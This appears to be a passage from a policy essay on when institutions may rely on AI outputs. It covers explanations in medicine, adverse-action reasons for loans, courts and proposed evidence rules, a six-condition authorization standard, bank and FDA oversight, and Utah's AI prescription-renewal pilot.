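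Commentators on the paper objected that facts and values aren't always so easy to separate in medicine. If the system reports "high risk" instead of 20%, for example, its developers have already chosen a threshold, and the physician may not notice. Durán and Jongsma agree in their response that it is still an open question how much weight such systems should have in treatment decisions. They add that physicians don't have to become programmers, but must at least be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and whether the input data are good.

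Acting on a correct prediction can be dangerous. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that ranked pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The ranking was correct because hospitals usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive care. A hospital that used it to decide who could go home would have discharged people who needed intensive care. Knowing the reason for the low risk would have prevented the mistake, and so would a trial that tested the decision to send people home rather than only the prediction.

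In diagnosis, a system's reasons mainly help physicians detect errors, and other evidence can sometimes replace them. If a cheap, safe test can confirm the diagnosis, the physician should order it whether or not the system gives reasons. Even without such a test, ignoring a system known to be better than physicians at diagnosing this kind of patient would harm more people than it protects. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, conclude that if AI surpasses practitioners, they will have at least a presumptive duty to align their verdicts with the AI's.

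The physician owes the patient a different kind of explanation. A patient choosing between surgery and medication needs to know the risks and benefits of each, and may care more about avoiding pain than about living longer. Durán and Jongsma therefore suggest that a system should offer several suitable treatments instead of only the one it ranks first. The physician can explain those options without being able to explain the algorithm.

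### Relying on a machine and trusting a doctor

Reliance and trust may also differ. In *Limits of trust in medical AI*, Hatherley (2020) argues that people can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them. A patient who misses an operation because an alarm clock failed will be annoyed, but one whose surgeon forgot to come will feel let down, because the surgeon had taken on a responsibility. Hatherley fears that trust between patients and doctors will suffer if patients have to rely on AI.

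Other philosophers define trust more loosely, as relying on something without monitoring it much, and in that sense people can trust software. *Misplaced Trust and Distrust* describes a fierce debate in which sceptics call trust in machines a category error and worry that the word will help companies appear ethical. In *Before and beyond trust*, Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues argue that trust is the wrong foundation for the public's relationship with medical AI.

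Much of this dispute is about the word "trust", and premise 6 requires only reliance. But Hatherley's distinction does identify something no accuracy score can supply, a person who answers for the decision. Durán and Jongsma think physicians can fill this role, since they already take responsibility for using MRI scanners they don't fully understand. Even if a physician can't vouch for each answer from a system that diagnoses better than they do, they can vouch for having good grounds to use it for a particular patient.

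### A refused loan

In the United States, a bank that refuses someone credit must give specific reasons, however accurate its system is. This requirement comes from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the rule that it is insufficient to say the applicant "failed to achieve a qualifying score".

Under *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, the reasons a bank discloses must be the principal factors it actually considered or scored. One acceptable method is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who just passed. Suppose those people average 25 points for length of residence and 30 for existing debts, and an applicant gets 10 and 20. The shortfalls are 15 and 10 points, so the notice would list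 length of residence first.

The law requires the bank to state truthfully which factors led to the refusal, but not to explain how or why they counted against the applicant, or to understand why they predict default. The bank can give "length of residence" as a reason, or "age of automobile", even if the car's age has no clear connection with repaying a loan.

Even this limited reason can expose an error. If the applicant has lived in the same flat for 12 years, a refusal based on "length of residence" suggests that the bank has the wrong data. Colorado will go further from January 2027. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that banks will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny a loan, and let them correct mistakes.

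But a bank that has never made a mistake must still give its reasons to an applicant who demands them, and the applicant may respond by paying off debts and applying again. The bank owes the reasons partly to the applicant, so premise 6 fails as a general rule.

A language model makes this duty harder to meet. It can easily write "length of residence" in a letter, but that is a lawful reason only if length of residence contributed to the refusal. In 2022 the CFPB said that lenders could not use complex algorithms that left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022). The bureau withdrew that guidance, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), in May 2025, but Regulation B still requires lenders to give the reasons. The main changes to the regulation that took effect in July 2026 concern other matters, such as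 removing the test for policies with unequal effects, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). A bank could avoid the difficulty by making the decision with a simple scoring formula and using the language model only to collect the documents.

### A judgment that the loser can appeal

Suppose the dispute over the café lease goes to trial, and the judge can consult an AI system. The state's highest court would uphold 97% of the system's answers, a higher rate than for any judge's rulings. The system answers that the café owner owes the rent. The judge rules for the landlord and gives the system's track record as the only reason.

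The owner wants to appeal because the landlord took back the keys and agreed to end the lease. But an appeal has to identify a mistake, and neither the owner nor the appeal court can tell whether the system missed the agreement or treated it as unproven or irrelevant. The court can review only the system's 97% accuracy record, which is the same in every case and so can't show whether this is one of the 3% of cases the system gets wrong.

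Reasons would help people find that case, but they would matter even if the system were never wrong. The court is using state power to take the owner's money, so the owner has a claim to hear why their argument failed. Other tenants also need the reasons to know whether the ruling would apply to them.

An AI system's record of correct answers sometimes means less than it seems to. If no court has decided whether a landlord must look for a new tenant for an empty shop, a judge who rules on the question helps settle the law. The system can predict how the highest court would rule, but its prediction doesn't supply an argument for ruling that way.

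Courts accept some decisions without reasons, and juries often give only a verdict. A jury has authority because the law assigns certain questions to ordinary citizens, who decide them under a judge's instructions that the losing side can challenge. This authority doesn't depend on a record of being right, which nobody keeps, so a machine would not gain it by being more accurate.

A judge could still use the system as a check by drafting a ruling before consulting it. If the two disagreed, the judge could go back to the file and look for anything they had missed, but they would have to be careful not to give in too easily. Durán and Jongsma describe COMPAS, which estimates whether defendants will reoffend, as highly accurate, but cite studies in which it had a bad influence on judges' decisions. If the judge in the café case looks again and still finds no good argument for the landlord, they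 should rule for the owner.

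## What laws and professions require before an output is relied on

A surgeon may be able to do an operation but lack permission to do it at a particular hospital. The hospital first requires evidence of training and past results, and it can withdraw permission later. Authorization is a responsible institution's decision that a system may be used for a stated purpose. For AI, the institution must decide who may use which system for what, how much evidence is enough, and who is responsible for errors. A test score can provide some of the evidence but can't settle the other questions.

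### A proposal with six conditions

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, propose a general standard for such decisions. The fallacy is to demand that people understand a model's inner workings before using it for sensitive work. Hospitals authorize surgeons without a theory of how their brains reach decisions. Understanding a mechanism also doesn't guarantee control over it. In a clinical study they cite, there was a gap of 53 percentage points between detecting hazards in a model's internal representations and getting its output to reflect them. Konrad and colleagues still want evidence about the inner workings, alongside behavioural tests, independent review and the views of people the system affects.

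An institution would authorise a specific use of a model by a specific organisation, never the model in general, because a model's skill can change sharply between similar tasks. In a field experiment, AI improved consultants' work on many tasks, but on one complex management problem, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution.

Konrad and colleagues distinguish three kinds of verifier. Formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, give a decisive answer within a defined system. Empirical verifiers, such as clinical trials and crash statistics, give evidence about probabilities. Social-normative verifiers, such as appeals against refused loans, are institutional checks on decisions that affect people's rights. Unit tests count as empirical verifiers because they cover only some cases.

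Each use must then meet six conditions: a defined scope, independent checks, monitoring, accountability, a way for affected people to contest the result, and a procedure for withdrawing permission. A condition scores 1 if it is present and sufficiently documented, and 0 if it isn't. The overall result is the lowest score:

result = min(v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅, v₆)

A single 0 therefore blocks the use, however strong the other five conditions are.

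### A tool for discharge instructions

A hospital might want an AI tool to draft the instructions patients take home, which list their medicines, warning signs and next appointment.

| Condition | What the hospital has | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Written approval for adults leaving the general medical wards, who receive 94% of the letters | 1 |
| Independent checks | A nurse compares each letter with the patient's record | 1 |
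| Monitoring | Staff keep a file of complaints, but nobody measures the error rate | 0 |
| Accountability | The medical director answers for the tool | 1 |
| Contestability | Patients can phone to ask the reason for an instruction and get a corrected letter within a day | 1 |
| Revocation | The director must pause the tool if more than 2% of letters contain a serious error | 1 |

The average is 83%, but the minimum is 0, so the hospital is not yet allowed to use the tool. This seems right, because after an update the tool might start leaving out instructions to stop old medicines, and a patient who kept taking one might think the illness was making them feel worse.

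The hospital could fix this by having a pharmacist recheck 100 random letters a month and pausing the tool if three or more contain a serious error. If 1% of letters normally still contain a serious error after the nurse's check, this rule would cause a false alarm about once a year. If the rate rose to 5%, the hospital would have an 88% chance of noticing within a month.

The example also shows that the conditions depend on each other. The director could not know that the error rate had passed 2% until someone measured it, so a strict assessor would have given revocation a 0 as well.

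### What a yes-or-no score misses

A score of 1 shows that a safeguard exists, but not how good it is. A nurse who glances at each letter for ten seconds could earn the same 1 as a pharmacist who spends ten minutes on it. Someone must also decide whether 94% of use within the approved scope is enough. Konrad and colleagues respond to the concern about false precision by requiring institutions to publish all six scores, use independent assessors and report disagreements. They add that no one can hide a missing safeguard by strengthening another. But a hospital could still write an impressive monitoring plan and then not follow it.

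Konrad and colleagues use three levels instead of two when they assess existing US rules. The table gives their ratings for three of the five fields they cover.

| Field | Scope | Checks | Monitoring | Accountability | Contestability | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | High | High | Low | High | Medium | Medium |
| Credit | High | Medium | Low | High | High | Medium |
| Criminal justice | Medium | Low | Low | High | Low | Low |

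All five fields have at least one low rating. If "low" counts as 0, the minimum rule gives medicine, with one low rating, the same score as criminal justice, with four, so the full set of ratings is much more informative than the minimum. The ratings describe the rules around AI systems, so a careful hospital could still pass by adding its own monitoring.

Konrad and colleagues offer no evidence that their standard would block harmful tools better than current practice does. Researchers could test this by having assessors score 100 older tools against the standard, without knowing what became of them, and then checking whether the tools that failed it had caused more harm than those that passed.

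### Rules for lawyers and courts

Lawyers generally don't need anyone's approval to use a particular AI tool. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies their existing duties to generative AI. They must understand a tool's limits, protect clients' confidences, supervise staff who use it and be truthful to courts. How thoroughly they must check the output depends on the tool and the task. The opinion is advisory, since each state sets its own binding rules.

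Florida has had a more specific rule since 15 June 2026. Anyone who signs a court filing, whether or not they have a lawyer, represents that its legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The Supreme Court of Florida (2026) lets judges punish violations with anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. It also prohibits local courts from requiring people to disclose their use of AI. That prohibition is sensible, because a false citation does the same harm whether a person or an AI wrote it.

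Under the rule, signers promise that there are good grounds for a document "to the best of" their knowledge, but their promise about citations has no such qualification, so even an honest mistake seems to break it. Yet the café owner's brief described earlier would satisfy the citation requirement, since *Marsh* exists and the quotation is exact. Checking that a case exists can also go wrong. Westlaw and Lexis both briefly carried the full text of one of the invented decisions in *Mata v. Avianca* after the judge attached it to his ruling, according to the UNC Law Library.

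A proposed federal rule would come closer to testing the AI system itself. Suppose the café's landlord wants to prove the market rent with an AI system's estimate, without calling a property valuer as a witness. Under the text quoted in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, the judge would have to apply Rule 702's standards for expert witnesses, which require sufficient data and a reliable method, reliably applied to the case. The rule would exempt the output of basic scientific instruments.

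Rule 707 is a long way from taking effect. In June 2026 the committee that oversees federal court rules sent it back for revision and further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Critics had called the draft too broad or premature, or feared it would cause lengthy side disputes. LexVisio's *Federal rules committee still reviewing AI expert witnesses* (2026) reports that the drafters scheduled a meeting with technical experts for 15 October. Even before the June decision, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) said the rule could not take effect for more than three years.

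### Bank guidance that leaves out language models

SR 11-7, issued in 2011, was the main US guidance on banks' use of models until three federal regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the new version as more closely tailored to each bank's risks. The new version covers how banks should develop, test and monitor models, and who should be responsible for them.

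The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic. In the earlier loan example, it would therefore cover a statistical model that estimated the 3% default rate, but probably not the script that added up the interest rate, and certainly not the language model that advised on the bakery. Regulators won't criticise a bank for ignoring the guidance.

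In November the OCC partly filled the gap with a framework for its bank examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is a recent executive order's new name for AI in general. The OCC suggests that controls should depend on the consequences of failure and on how much a system can do without a person, rather than on how advanced the system is. A simple program that can send payments may therefore need stricter controls than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The two invoice-paying agents described earlier show why this makes sense.

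The framework has sixteen parts, including permitted use, human control, monitoring, testing and independent challenge, so it covers much of what the six conditions cover. But it has no minimum rule, and Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework doesn't create supervisory expectations for banks. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published its own questions and risk tiers for examiners, as Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. A bank that uses a language model to assess borrowers may therefore face detailed questions, but neither the April guidance nor the OCC's framework requires it to show beforehand that the model assesses them well. The bank must still give refused applicants specific reasons.

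### Medical software after its release

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many AI systems as medical devices but exempts some software that advises professionals. One test for exemption, according to Konrad and colleagues, is whether the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software. A program that suggests a drug and shows the relevant guideline could pass this test, but a system whose diagnosis no physician can reconstruct could not.

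The test is whether a physician can review the advice, but a busy physician may not do so, and the experiments on human review described earlier show that even those who do can miss errors. An exemption based on review is therefore safest when someone has measured how many errors reviewers catch.

The FDA's oversight is weaker after a device goes on sale. Konrad and colleagues cite a 2024 review of documents for 692 AI devices. Only 62 devices (9.0%) had documents that included a prospective study for post-market surveillance, which is a study planned in advance to follow how a device performs in ordinary use. The other devices may still be monitored, and manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries. But injury reports are unlikely to reveal that a scanner is gradually missing more tumours.

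Konrad and colleagues say that this gap would directly block authorization under their standard. That would stop up to 630 of the 692 devices. Suppose 35 devices are harmful, and these are as likely as the others to lack a study. The rule would then block about 32 harmful devices and nearly 600 sound ones. For devices already in use, it would probably be better to set a deadline for starting a study and withdraw only those with no study under way by then.

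The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them. These include many medical devices, as well as systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The Act also requires risk management, documentation and human oversight. Under the 2024 text, the rules would apply from August 2026 for uses such as credit scoring and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, so banks and hospitals would need to check whether the original dates still apply before planning around them.

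### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has gone further than most places toward letting an AI system act without a person approving each case. In January 2026 it announced the first state-approved programme in the United States in which AI can legally take part in decisions to renew prescriptions (Utah Department of Commerce, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026). The state's partner, Doctronic, runs an AI health assistant. State and federal law don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

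A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against a national database, then asks the patient about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and overdue laboratory tests. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but can't start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. It must pass complicated cases to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any time.

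The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), published by the Utah Department of Commerce, reduces physician review of the AI's prescription renewals in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a physician reviews each renewal afterwards. After that, physicians review only 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The agreement lists measures for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no minimum for any of them.

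Revocation is a strength of the agreement, since the state can end it at any time and for any reason. The agreement also changes who answers for errors. Patients can still sue the company, but the state agrees not to discipline a clinician just for being the named prescriber on a renewal the AI handled, so the name on the prescription offers less protection than it normally would.

The early results are encouraging but limited. TechTarget reports that during the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. These physicians worked for Doctronic and the sample was small, but the state has started an independent review. In *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills*, Yesil (2026)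 reports 97% agreement after a second review.

At these rates, 1,000 requests would lead to 720 recommended renewals, and physicians would still disagree with about 22 of them after the second review. In the third phase, a check of 5% to 10% of renewals would catch only one or two of those 22. The disagreements may not be dangerous. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the risk in each disputed case as minor to moderate. Outside testers found weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit, though the state considered harm to typical users unlikely.

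Yesil points out that agreement with physicians doesn't prove that renewals are safe. The approved drugs include iron tablets and two painkillers that can cause ulcers, ibuprofen and naproxen. The tired man with the bleeding ulcer could ask the system to renew both his painkiller and his iron, and truthfully say that he feels better. A good system might ask why he needs the iron, but if it didn't, a physician might approve the renewals too, and the case would count as agreement.

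The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) similarly objected that patients who renew without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. In April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter calling for the programme's immediate suspension and complaining that nobody had consulted the board. The state refused. *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) says that other medical professionals had reviewed the plan, that patients must still see a clinician at regular intervals, and that a physician was approving every renewal. The last point defends the first phase well, but not the later ones, when patients will get their drugs before any physician looks at the case.

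### The cost of waiting

Strict conditions can also harm patients by keeping useful tools from them. In its proposal to the state, Doctronic says that all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least part of the county. It also cites estimates that Americans' failure to take medicines as prescribed costs between $100 billion and $300 billion a year. A patient who can't get an appointment may run out of blood pressure tablets, and no one will record the harm in an accident report as a result of the rule that kept the AI away.

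Suppose 50,000 people a year would use a prescription renewal system. For every 10,000 users, it would prevent 20 serious harms by keeping people on their medicines and cause five through bad renewals. Delaying the system by a year would therefore result in a net 75 more serious harms. If it caused 40 harms per 10,000 users instead of five, the same delay would prevent a net 100.

A limited trial is a good way to find out which is true. With 1,250 patients, the number in Utah's first two phases, even the dangerous version would do net harm to only two or three people. It would have less than a 1% chance of causing no serious harm during the trial, so a clean result would be strong evidence against the dangerous version. This works only if someone follows up the patients, rather than just counting how often physicians agree with the AI.

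Konrad and colleagues argue that their standard would still allow some of AI's benefits. If a use has no adequate verifier, AI can advise a named person who makes the decision, though the benefit depends on that person having time. Low-stakes drafting could go ahead even where autonomous diagnosis could not. A hospital's discharge tool could write appointment reminders while the hospital sets up monitoring for the instructions about medicines.

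None of the six conditions requires a tool to be better than what it replaces. A renewal system could meet all six and help patients no more than a phone reminder to call their doctor. Utah planned to measure most benefits in the later phases, once it knew more about safety. After three months, it had only anecdotal evidence of benefits, such as help in several languages and at any hour. If the state keeps to that order, it will not yet have good evidence that the system improves anyone's health when it decides whether physicians should stop approving each renewal.
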